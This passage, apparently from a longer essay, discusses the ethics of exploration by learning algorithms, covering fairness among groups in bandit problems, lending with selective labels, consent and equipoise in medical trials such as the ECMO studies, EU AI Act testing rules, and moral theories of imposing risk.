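The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule gives every group some gain whenever that is possible. Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats groups in identical positions identically, it doesn't depend on the units in which each group measures its gains, and removing an alternative it didn't choose doesn't change its choice. In the example, B takes on about a quarter of the trials. The *price of fairness* is the share of the total saving that this division gives up, here 14%. In a simulation of the same example over only 3,000 rounds,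 Baek and Farias found a price of 6.5%.

They also applied the rule to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm. The learner chose a low, medium or high dose based on facts such as the patient's age, weight and genes. The table shows regret for three racial groups, which the paper labels A, B and C.

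| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Least total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the least total regret, group C bears 90% of the regret and saves 7.6 by sharing. The Nash solution raises C's saving to 24.6 and lowers the total saving by 0.8%. When Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead, the total saving fell by about 6%. However, C still bears 68% of the regret under the Nash solution, and A bears none, because the rule divides savings without equalising burdens. The figures are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, so no patient received a dose this way. The model also scores a dose only as right or wrong, although an overdose of a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding.

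The price of fairness is sometimes higher. In randomly generated problems, the median was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. But when one group could use every option and each of the others could use only two, it was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, Blanchard and Goyal (2025) try to protect the worst-off group directly by minimizing the largest regret of any group. Their algorithm spreads trials of options still in doubt as widely as it can while capping each group's expected loss, so a group does fewer of these trials if the options look especially bad for it. Cooperation cuts the worst-off group's regret to about a tenth of what it would be alone if 100 groups share all their options, but doesn't help if they share none. Baek and Farias warn that rules that put the worst-off group first can give up much more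 of the total saving than the Nash solution does. With 25 groups, the share they guarantee is on the order of 1/25, compared with 1/5 for the Nash solution. Mathematics can show how much saving each rule gives up, but people still have to decide which kind of fairness justifies the loss.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

If a learner never explores on purpose, nobody has to decide whom to burden. Natural differences between people can sometimes keep such a *greedy* learner from getting stuck. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows when these differences are enough. In its model, d measurements describe each option in each round, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. An adversary can choose the measurements, but random variation with standard deviation σ, representing the natural differences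 between people, then shifts them a little.

If the same weights apply to every option, the greedy learner needs no starting data, because each choice provides information about all the options. For example, if income affects repayment in the same way for everybody, a lender can learn that effect from any varied group of borrowers. The learner's regret is at most on the order of √(T × d)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

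If each option has its own weights, experience with one doesn't carry over to the others, so the learner needs a starting sample of each. Kannan and colleagues prove that a sample size that grows with 1/σ¹² is enough, where σ measures the natural variety among people. Halving σ multiplies that size by 4,096. They also prove that the learner can fail if the sample is smaller than roughly 1/σ², which only quadruples when σ halves. The true requirement lies somewhere between the two. In their example of failure, an unlucky sample makes the better option look worse. People vary too little for the learner to pick that option often, so the learner's estimate of it hardly improves and the mistakes continue.

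Raghavan and colleagues add that with enough variety, a greedy learner does nearly as well as any other algorithm, and the harm that a majority does to a minority almost disappears. In the bridge example, this variety is missing because most drivers have no choice. Greedy learning is therefore a good option where people differ in many ways and what the learner finds out about one person applies to others. A designer has to check both conditions before relying on it.

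### Loans that nobody makes

Lending often fails to meet these conditions, because a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose first data set contained no repaid loans from a group that made up 15% of the population. The lender's model rejected everyone in the group, and so did every later version, because the lender never collected the data that would have corrected the mistake.

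The lender could not have noticed this from its own figures. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random person who would repay above a random person who wouldn't. On the lender's own data the model scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 of a lender that had started with representative data. On the whole population it scored 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the other lender.

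Poor records can have the same effect. In another of their examples, 70 of 100 similar applicants would repay, but 40% of the repayments are recorded as defaults. The lender sees only 42 repayments, concludes that these applicants are more likely to default than to repay, and refuses them all. The 70 reliable borrowers get no loan and so can't build up a credit history, which leaves their next application no stronger.

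Some random approvals would correct the first lender's mistake but wouldn't help the second lender, whose new records would contain the same errors. Random approvals can also hurt borrowers, since someone who gets a loan by chance and can't repay it ends up with a damaged credit record. Chien and colleagues also consider *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get a loan. This works if the change makes them more likely to repay, but not if it only improves their score. When a lender doesn't know which changes make repayment more likely, Chien and colleagues suggest combining recourse with random approvals.

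Lenders can also estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called *reject inference*, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses predicted outcomes for refused people, because a measure of fairness based only on accepted people misses any disparity among those refused. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case where applicants may also change in response to the lender's model. These methods avoid experimenting on borrowers. But if refused applicants behave differently from accepted ones with similar records, the estimates will be wrong, and the lender can discover this only by making some of the loans.

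Similarly, in medicine, a group excluded from trials avoids their harms but still bears a burden of exploration, because it loses the benefits. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) explains that vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, partly because of possible harm to the fetus. As a result, these women and their infants often go without protection against dangerous infections. Women in general have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, but few trials examine sex differences.

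### People and animals outside the system

The groups in these models all use the system and can all gain from what it learns, but parole doesn't fit this description. If a parole board releases a prisoner partly to find out whether its prediction of violence is right, the prisoner gains his freedom, and the person he might attack bears the risk. Kannan and colleagues mention that releasing someone with a high estimated risk may be unfair to society at large. A self-driving car that tries out a new way of merging similarly puts the driver in the next lane at risk.

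The Nash solution has no good way to include bystanders. Someone who never uses the system would have no regret alone, so sharing data can't save them any. The logarithm of their saving is then minus infinity under every policy, and the rule can't choose between policies. A separate limit on harm to bystanders is more suitable, but only if the designers remember to count them.

Designers are even more likely to leave out animals. A robot lawnmower whose cost function covers only people and property isn't penalized for hitting hedgehogs, so it can learn a faster route that runs over them. Drug developers deliberately shift early casualties from people to animals by testing compounds on mice before giving them to patients. If animal suffering counts morally, this testing reduces the harm to people but doesn't remove all the harm of exploration. Many people think the exchange is justified because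 a mouse's death matters less than a person's, which is a reason to give the mouse less weight but not to ignore it.

### Whether the learner itself can be harmed

Moving a learner into a simulator protects pedestrians because the crashes happen inside a computer. The American writer Brian Tomasik questions whether such training is harmless. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he argues that present-day learning programs have a very small but nonzero moral importance, based on parallels between reinforcement learning and the way animal brains learn from reward and punishment. If sentience comes in degrees, a simple learner might have a tiny amount of it. Even if sentience is all or nothing, Tomasik thinks people should assign some probability to these programs having experiences that matter. He doesn't consider the programs an urgent priority, but he expects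 the question to become more important as industry uses more of them.

On this view, the number of falls could matter a great deal. The simulated four-legged robot in an earlier experiment fell 37,600 times when it trained without protection, and a simulator can run thousands of copies at once. If each fall has any weight above zero, even a very small one, the total could add up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a different worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, and a superintelligent machine could run huge numbers of such simulations to study human psychology and then delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom calls this *mind crime*. It suggests a limit to how realistic designers should make their simulators, because a simulated pedestrian who reacts exactly as a real person would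 is ideal for training a self-driving car but might also be conscious, and the car could then hurt them.

Bostrom also considers designers who imitate evolution by generating many candidate minds, keeping the best and discarding the rest. Natural evolution involved enormous suffering, and he warns that a similar search for humanlike intelligence could repeat it in a computer, where the discarded candidates would suffer.

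The usual reply is that present learners have no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for them. This is convincing for simple learners. The program that chose between treatments A and B by Thompson sampling stores four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each treatment, and it is hard to see what in it could suffer. A negative reward isn't evidence of pain either. In a task of fixed length, adding 10 to every reward can make them all positive without changing the best policy.

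The reply is less secure for large neural networks, because researchers only partly understand how they work and there is no agreed test for whether a program has experiences. This uncertainty doesn't justify exposing pedestrians, who can certainly be hurt, to a car that could have practised in a simulator. But it gives designers some reason to avoid simulating people in more detail than a task needs, and to store discarded candidates instead of deleting them, so that they can restore them if discarding them was a mistake.

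## Consent and uncertainty: what medical research asks of experiments

Medical researchers have argued for decades about when they may expose one person to harm for the benefit of others later, and they work under stricter rules than most other experimenters. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* traces those rules to Nazi medical experiments and to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for four decades. The Nuremberg Code followed in 1947 and the Belmont Report in 1979.

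The Belmont Report starts from respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires *informed consent*, which means that participants must receive the relevant facts, understand them and agree without pressure. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and show that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks. Justice requires fair selection, so researchers may not recruit prisoners or poor patients merely because they are easy to reach.

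The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, requires an independent ethics committee to approve a study before it begins and allows the committee to suspend it later. If the risks outweigh the benefits, or if the results are already conclusive, researchers must consider whether to change the study or stop it at once. They normally have to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. Under the 2024 version, they must also weigh the harm of leaving a vulnerable group out against the harm of including it, which is relevant to the exclusion of pregnant women from vaccine trials.

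### Equipoise

A doctor who chooses between two treatments at random seems to break the duty to give each patient the better one. The usual defence is *equipoise*, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In its strict form, equipoise requires the individual doctor to be uncertain, and that uncertainty rarely lasts long. After one failure on A and one success on B, as in the earlier example, the odds are already five to one that B is better.

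In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard, *clinical equipoise*, which requires only "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians". A trial can therefore continue even if the doctors who run it have made up their minds. Ware's *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989) adds that an outside board can represent the wider community and decide when the disagreement has ended.

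Experts can also lose their doubts before there is much evidence. Researchers at seven Israeli hospitals wanted to test continuous carbon dioxide monitoring in premature babies under 1 kg. According to *A Moving Target*, the ethics boards refused to let them randomise, because they thought it wrong to leave a baby unmonitored while a monitor was free. Which babies were monitored therefore depended on whether a monitor happened to be available.

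### The ECMO trials

A newborn's failing lungs may need only a few days to recover. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does their work in the meantime. A pump draws blood from a large vein, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it to the body. The treatment requires surgery, and the drugs used to stop the blood from clotting can cause bleeding in the brain.

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports a randomised trial of ECMO. Before the trial, the researchers had results from 55 dying babies who received ECMO over nine years. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg, 28 survived. The researchers felt obliged to run a randomised comparison but did not want to deny half the babies a treatment that might save their lives. They therefore used the *randomised play-the-winner* rule, which works like drawing from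 an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, a statistician draws a ball at random to choose the treatment, then puts it back. If the baby survives, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, a ball for the other one. The draws stop when the urn has gained ten balls of one kind.

The trial ran at the University of Michigan from October 1982 to April 1984 and admitted only babies with an expected death rate of at least 80%. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care (a ventilator and drugs) and died. The next eight draws all assigned ECMO, and all eight babies survived, which met the stopping rule. Two more babies then received ECMO without a draw. All eleven ECMO babies left hospital, but three died later.

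The rule was likely to produce such a lopsided trial. If every baby on ECMO survives and every other baby dies, each result adds an ECMO ball, so baby number k has a 1/(k + 1) chance of receiving conventional care. Out of ten babies, about two would receive conventional care on average. The chance that exactly one does is 27%, and the chance that none does is 9%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Under the same assumption, three pairs would have put about three babies on conventional care on average and cut the chance of having none to 2%.

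Critics were not convinced and, as Ware recounts, noted that the one baby on conventional care had been the most severely ill in the trial. Another hospital reported at the same time that all 15 of its babies with the same condition had survived on a modified form of ventilation. If the two treatments had been equally good, the rule would have picked the new one half the time.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston therefore began a second trial in February 1986. At two local hospitals, 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died on conventional care in 1982 and 1983. An ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been large enough to detect the difference the researchers expected, but eight or more of the babies on conventional care might have died. They planned instead to randomise evenly until four babies in one group had died, and then to give all later babies the other treatment.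 After 19 babies, four of the ten on conventional care had died and none of the nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one died.

British doctors still had doubts, partly because they feared that ECMO would save babies who would then live with severe disabilities. All five British ECMO centres agreed to offer it to newborns only within a randomised trial, so parents who wanted it had to accept random assignment. The trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995, and stopped early when an independent committee monitoring the data saw a clear advantage for ECMO (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*).

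| Trial | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, play-the-winner rule | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, even randomisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, ECMO for everyone | – | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom, even randomisation | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002) combined these three trials with a small one from Syracuse, New York. They estimated that ECMO prevents one death for every three babies treated, with no greater risk of severe disability among the survivors.

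### What the parents knew

In both American trials, researchers asked for consent only after the random draw, and only from parents whose baby was to receive ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that distraught parents cannot take in a choice between two treatments, and that they may feel guilty about their choice if the baby dies. The other parents did not learn that the study existed. Two review boards approved this procedure for the Boston trial, though Ware concedes that it raises difficult questions.

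Berry (1989), in *Comment*, considered the Boston trial unethical. He thought the researchers should have told all the parents everything they knew and let them choose, even though nearly all would have chosen ECMO and the comparison would have been weaker. He also thought equipoise was too easy to satisfy. There is nearly always some uncertainty and some dissenting expert, so by either definition equipoise about ECMO still existed after the trial and would have permitted another one. Researchers could instead compare new patients with earlier ones. If the Boston doctors had given ECMO to everyone, they could have compared 1 death among 29 babies with 11 deaths among the 13 earlier ones.

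The trial provides some evidence against relying on earlier patients. Judging by the old records, 85% of babies would die on conventional care, but only 40% of those given it in the trial did. With such small numbers the difference could be chance, but Ware also acknowledges that his team found the 13 earlier babies by searching the records for a group with high mortality, which would exaggerate the danger. Berry's objection to the secrecy does not depend on which of them was right about the statistics, because parents who have not heard of a treatment cannot ask for it.

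### Was it kinder to favour the apparent winner?

Unequal groups were probably better for the Michigan babies. With equal groups, six of the twelve would have received conventional care. If 80% of babies died without ECMO, about five would have died instead of one.

The effect on later babies is harder to judge. Macrae and Field (2016) write in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the early American trials slowed the spread of ECMO outside the United States. In the British trial, about 24 more babies died on conventional care than would have died at the ECMO group's rate. A more convincing first trial might have prevented some of those deaths. If five of six babies had died on conventional care and none of six on ECMO, the evidence would have been strong, because chance alone would put all five deaths in the conventional group less than 1% of the time. But if the true death rate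 on conventional care was closer to Boston's 40%, two or three deaths would have proved little. A trial of twelve babies also could not have answered the British worry about disability. The Michigan trial still persuaded some doctors, though not others. *The Story of ECMO*, a later retrospective, calls it the critical trial, and ECMO became standard practice between 1980 and 2000.

### The debate since then

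The Michigan rule is one form of *response-adaptive randomisation*, which changes patients' chances of receiving each treatment as results come in. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that researchers made little use of such methods for the next 20 years because of the ECMO controversy. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same urn rule but began with equal randomisation to get enough patients into the control group. Large cancer trials and a pneumonia trial that enrolled COVID-19 patients have since used Thompson sampling or similar methods. One statistician advised colleagues in 2020 to "Just Say No" to response-adaptive randomisation, and opinion is still divided.

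The strongest statistical objection to shifting patients towards the apparent winner is that the mix of patients can change during a trial. Suppose the patients who join late are healthier, and by then most of them receive the treatment that had an early lucky streak. Their better health makes that treatment look more effective than it is. In simulations with 100 patients and two equally good treatments, a rule that strongly favoured the apparent winner produced a false positive in 5% of trials when the success rate stayed constant, but in almost 25% when it drifted upwards by 24 percentage points. With a rule that shifted patients only slightly, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%. Statisticians can correct for drift, but the correction usually makes it harder to detect a real difference.

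Supporters reply that critics tend to judge all response-adaptive methods by the most aggressive ones. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* compares several rules in a simulated trial of 200 patients, where one treatment succeeds in 25% of cases and the other in 35%.

| Rule | Average successes | Chance of over 20 more patients on the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 6.9% |
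| Drop-the-loser, another urn rule | 61 | 0.0% |
| Thompson sampling, slowed at first | 63 | 3.8% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% |

Even a coin toss sometimes puts many more patients on the worse treatment, which the gentle urn rule almost never does. But the gentle rule adds only one success in 200 patients. A formula from 2001 has a similarly small effect. It assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of the treatments' success rates, which minimises the number of failures for a given statistical power. If 70% of patients survive on treatment A and 50% on treatment B, the formula puts 54% of patients on A, and fewer than two extra patients survive in a trial of 200. A trial of two treatments can therefore be slightly better for its patients with almost no loss of evidence, but larger gains usually lead to the conflict between care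 and evidence described earlier.

Some critics say that unequal chances break equipoise, because they show that one treatment is already favoured. The paper answers that clinical equipoise concerns a community of experts, whose opinions need not split evenly. This meets the objection in principle but offers little to a patient assigned the less promising treatment at odds of ten to one. Ware preferred the abrupt switch in Boston because, under a gradual rule, researchers may go on for a long time giving an occasional patient a treatment they believe to be worse.

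Consent also becomes harder. A patient has to understand that chance will decide their treatment and that the odds depend on how earlier patients fared. Someone who learns the current odds can work out which treatment is ahead and may refuse to join unless certain of getting it. *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) treats this as a conflict between the trial's need to explore treatments evenly and patients' wish to have it exploit what it has learned so far. The proposed design runs a short first stage, then shifts the odds towards the treatment that did better, just enough that patients prefer joining to staying out. The method works only if patients cannot see the interim results. They can know the rule in advance, so they agree to a procedure without knowing which treatment it currently favours. Trials already keep interim results secret to prevent bias,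 but here the secrecy also helps recruit people who might otherwise refuse.

### What a learning machine can satisfy

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply the Belmont principles to AI systems that, on their own, run experiments on users. They argue that designers should protect users' autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute it fairly. They consider the matter urgent because large populations depend on infrastructure such as transport and health care, where these systems pose risks that have received too little attention. They also warn that some common remedies may not work against such systems. In *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, a Microsoft project page, the same group complains of "very little by way of public debate" about how these experiments affect people.

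Equipoise is hard to maintain when a machine learns quickly. In the example of A and B, once 50 people have received each treatment, the worse one is ahead less than 2% of the time. A hospital might need a year to treat those 100 patients, but a website with 100 visitors a minute collects as many results in one minute. After that, every visitor given the worse option gets one that the system already estimates to be worse. The defence that experts still disagree is also weaker here, because the machine acts on a single set of probabilities without anyone else's input. Designers could restore some of this protection by having an outside board, rather than the algorithm alone, decide when a question is settled.

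Users can consent to a procedure in advance, much as patients do in Li and Slivkins's design. This requires the company to explain what the machine may try and what could go wrong, and to let people refuse without losing the whole service. The British parents could refuse the draw only by giving up ECMO. Bystanders cannot consent even to a procedure, since nobody knows in advance who they will be. Medical law often permits emergency research on unconscious patients, but generally only if the study might benefit them directly, and a car's experiment in merging would hardly do that for other drivers.

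A committee also can't review each action, because a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. But it can review the list of actions that the machine may try, the people it will expose and the amount of harm that ends the experiment. Boston's limit of four deaths shows how simple such a stopping rule can be. Unlike an average limit, it counts deaths from the start and never resets. It caps the number of deaths but, as Berry pointed out, it can reject the treatment with the better record. If six babies receive one treatment and four the other, the draws could end after four deaths in the first group even though three of the four babies in the second had also died. The rejected treatment would then have the higher survival rate, one third against one quarter.

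### The untested alternative

If every experiment required consent, a company would need its users' permission to compare two designs, but not to impose one of them on everybody on a manager's hunch. Petrie-Flom Center (2015) argued that it is sometimes more ethical to test A against B without consent than to impose A on everyone. It was responding to an outcry against Facebook, which had altered how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. People tend to associate risk and unequal power with experiments, but not with untested changes by powerful people, although an untested change exposes more people and may yield no knowledge.

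The blogger jefftk (2019) argues in *Experiments and Consent* that if it is acceptable to do A and acceptable to do B, it is acceptable to test one against the other. In the notorious experiments of the past, researchers did things that would have been wrong even if they had learned nothing, such as leaving syphilis untreated. On this view, Uber's fault in its self-driving tests was similar. It put a car on public roads that could not recognise pedestrians properly and would not brake to soften a collision, which was wrong whether or not Uber called the drive an experiment.

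The argument is convincing for a comparison of two headlines, and it rightly removes the advantage of companies that change things without measuring the results. It is less convincing when people have good reasons to want different things. Patients may reasonably disagree about whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment, so each option can be acceptable for those who choose it and wrong for those who don't. In a talk about tests in health systems, Meyer (2019), an American bioethicist who defends such experiments, lists three conditions, which are equipoise, the absence of such preferences, and the acceptability of temporary inequality. A learning machine also may not meet the argument's first premise. Somebody has examined both options before a comparison of A and B, but a machine that composes its own actions may try a third option that nobody has judged acceptable.

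### Whether people dislike experiments

Meyer and colleagues tested how the public reacts to randomized experiments in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that all doctors would have the steps printed on their badges, and others read that the steps would be listed on posters in the rooms. A third group read that the hospital would randomly assign patients to one policy or the other and compare the results. Across nine topics, including the design of self-driving vehicles, people often rated the comparison as inappropriate even though they accepted applying either policy to everyone. The effect was just as strong among relevant professionals and people with more scientific knowledge, and it persisted when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

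The marketing researchers Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn objected that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of the public objects only to badges and the other half only to posters. Each policy then has 50% approval, but an experiment that includes both may have none, because everyone objects to one of the policies. In six studies the researchers ran on corporate policies, participants accepted an experiment if they accepted all the policies in it, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. They rated an experiment that included an unacceptable policy as somewhat less bad than the policy itself.

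Meyer's group answered in 2020 with five further studies, in which 1,955 participants each rated both policies and the experiment. Many people disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies. Because each person rated all three, the objection about averages doesn't apply, and some aversion to experiments seems to be real, though the studies of Mislavsky and colleagues suggest that it depends on the setting. This aversion doesn't make an experiment wrong, but it weakens the claim that people would have agreed if asked, which companies need if they want to experiment without consent. In a survey that Straub describes in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, nearly 40% of users valued transparency about social-media experiments above anything else, including their purpose and effects. A company can provide transparency even where individual consent is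 impractical.

### The law on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules for testing high-risk AI systems on people before the systems go on the market. Article 60 covers tests outside the *regulatory sandboxes* in which authorities supervise a developer directly. As adopted, it applies from August 2026 to a list of uses that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending such testing to AI in more kinds of regulated products.

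The developer must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan is normally considered approved. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once, suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end the test.

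Article 61 requires informed consent before a person takes part in a test. The developer must explain the test's aims, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions reversed. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking would prevent the test, provided that the test doesn't harm those involved.

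The requirement of reversibility is stricter than anything in medical research, and no ECMO trial could have met it. In other respects the Act requires less than the EU's regulation on drug trials. That regulation requires an ethical review of every trial, a finding that the expected benefits justify the foreseeable risks, and a system for compensating people who are injured. Under Article 60, developers need an ethical review only if another law requires it, and people harmed in a test must rely on ordinary liability law. The Act defines the subject of a test as someone who participates in it, so it provides no consent procedure for bystanders. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle legislation.

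The largest gap comes after a system goes on sale. Article 60 then no longer applies, even if the system keeps learning from the people who use it, and changes that the developer specified in its original assessment don't require a new assessment. Data-protection law may still restrict what the developer does with personal data. But a drug company that wanted to compare two approved doses by assigning patients to them at random would normally need an ethics committee's approval and each patient's consent, while a company whose hiring software tries a new way of ranking applicants may need neither.

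## Whether later lives saved can justify casualties now

Other road users can't agree in advance to a driverless car's experiments. A company that puts them at risk therefore usually defends itself by pointing to the people it will save later. The full defence needs five premises:

1. Without exploration, later people keep suffering from worse solutions.
2. The harm that exploration prevents exceeds the harm it does.
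3. It is legitimate to add up harms to different people.
4. It is permissible to impose the risk on the people who face it.
5. No less harmful way yields the knowledge.

Anyone who accepts all five has to accept the casualties. Evidence can help show whether exploration prevents more harm than it causes and whether a safer method would have taught the same thing, but not whether people are morally allowed to add up harms or impose risks on one another.

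### An objection and a reply for each premise

Exploring now may only give later people the better solution a few years sooner, because another hospital or company would eventually find it. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in 1969 and called medical progress an optional goal, so that a society which conquers a disease slowly wrongs nobody. But progress is hardly optional for the patients who die during the delay. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year with treatment B instead of A loses 200 of them for every year of delay.

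Another objection to justifying casualties by later lives saved is that the benefits are a forecast, often made by the people who want to run the experiment. Suppose human drivers kill 12 people per billion miles, roughly the American average. A company releases cars that are 50% more dangerous, which drive a billion miles in a year and kill 6 more people than human drivers would have. If this experience brings forward by a year the date when cars twice as safe as human drivers take over 10 billion miles of driving a year, it saves 60 lives. If it brings the date forward by only a month, it saves 5 lives, fewer than the 6 extra deaths the trial caused. Defenders reply that a forecast of what happens without the trial is just as uncertain, and that a company can set in advance the number of casualties at which it will stop.

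The political philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up harms across people because it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who has a painful operation today benefits from it next year, but a pedestrian who dies in a road test doesn't benefit at all. Yet a rescuer who refused to add up harms would have no reason to save five drowning people instead of one. Many philosophers take a middle position and add up only harms of similar seriousness. On this view, deaths prevented later can be weighed against deaths now, but shorter waits for a taxi can't, however many passengers benefit.

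Most people at risk from a road test have not consented to it. But if everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive to work, since any journey might kill somebody. The question is therefore which risks people may impose on others, and the moral theories below give different answers.

A simulator, old records or a trained driver at the wheel might provide the same knowledge as a riskier trial. Defenders of such trials answer that some faults appear only in real use, and that people keep dying while engineers try the safer methods. These reasons justify only the part of a trial that the safer methods can't replace.

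### The utilitarian case

Utilitarians judge actions by their total effect on well-being. They accept adding up harms and have no separate rule against imposing a risk on someone for the benefit of others. They still have their own reasons to protect research subjects, though critics often infer that they would experiment on whoever is easiest to exploit.

Utilitarians can oppose experimenting on people without their consent because a scandal may damage trust in medicine. People may then avoid doctors, refuse vaccines and stay out of trials, which can do more harm than the experiment did good. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill also argued that people usually know and care most about what is good for them. A rule that lets them refuse may therefore produce the best results in the long run, even if some refusals are mistakes. Utilitarians also oppose badly designed studies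 because they put people at risk without producing useful knowledge.

They count some harms that research rules tend to overlook, such as those to bystanders, to animals and to patients who wait while a committee deliberates. They also consider a study's total risk, not only the risk to each participant. Suppose researchers can test a vaccine by deliberately infecting 100 volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, or by enrolling 30,000 people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each person in the smaller study faces ten times the risk, but the expected number of deaths is 0.01, compared with 0.3 in the larger one.

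However, this protection depends on its consequences. If a company could be sure of keeping a useful but deadly test secret, the argument from trust would no longer apply. Utilitarians can answer that companies are bad at judging whether a test will stay secret, so a rule without exceptions works best. That is probably true in practice, but critics think the test would be wrong even if no one ever found out.

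### Using people as means

Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. This explains what was wrong at Tuskegee, where researchers needed the men to stay ill to study the disease. Engineers running a road test, by contrast, do not need anyone to die, and would still learn what they wanted if everyone stayed out of the car's way. Kantians generally condemn harm caused as a side effect much less severely than harm used as a means.

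A company that studies how pedestrians react to its car does use those pedestrians, though. Kant required that a person could agree to what is done, which is weaker than requiring actual consent. People could agree to a cautious test on familiar streets if they knew about it. It is much harder to see how they could agree to a test whose dangers the company conceals.

The Kantian objection is therefore strong against some experiments but gives little guidance about how much risk of harm is acceptable as a side effect. It is also hard to reconcile with ethics committees stopping willing adults from joining very dangerous studies, since respecting the adults' decision would seem to mean letting them join.

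### Complaints before and after the harm

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. His theory, *contractualism*, compares one person's complaint with another's and doesn't add complaints together. Whether it permits a risky act can depend on when people make their complaints. On the *ex ante* view, they complain before anybody knows who will suffer, so each person discounts the harm by its probability. On the *ex post* view, the eventual victim complains about the whole harm. Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

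Suppose a road test gives each of a million residents a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the safer cars that result cut each resident's risk by three in a million. Judged by each resident's prospects before the test (ex ante), everyone gains, so nobody has a complaint. Judged by who actually dies (ex post), the test probably kills one resident, but without it about three others die, and each of them has a complaint as strong as that resident's. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to decide between equally strong complaints.

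The two views differ more sharply if the only benefit is a shorter wait for taxis. People routinely accept tiny risks for convenience, so the test may still be acceptable ex ante. It is unacceptable ex post, because a death outweighs any one person's wait. But the same reasoning would rule out ordinary taxis, which also cause deaths for the sake of convenience.

The ex ante view has its own problem, which is that a test can seem permissible merely because nobody knows whom it will harm. Suppose the car's software is certain to hit one resident because it can't recognise her unusual wheelchair. As long as nobody investigates, everyone's risk appears to be one in a million and the test seems permissible. Once an engineer identifies her, the test becomes wrong, so a company would have a reason not to investigate. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective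 risk instead of the estimated risk, which would give the woman's complaint full weight from the start. This suits learning machines well, because a software fault may endanger the same kind of person every time.

Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit a lottery that picks citizens for fatal medical experiments, if the resulting medicines raise everyone's life expectancy. Frick answers by dividing such a scheme into stages and requiring a justification for each. After the draw, the researchers would have to justify killing a person they know by name, which they could not do. A road test can avoid such a stage, because the testers can send out the car without knowing whom it will hit.

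Even if a test is permissible, its victims may have a claim to compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why they would. If the victim had no complaint when the company imposed the risk, it is unclear why the company should owe her anything afterwards.

### Risk as a fair exchange

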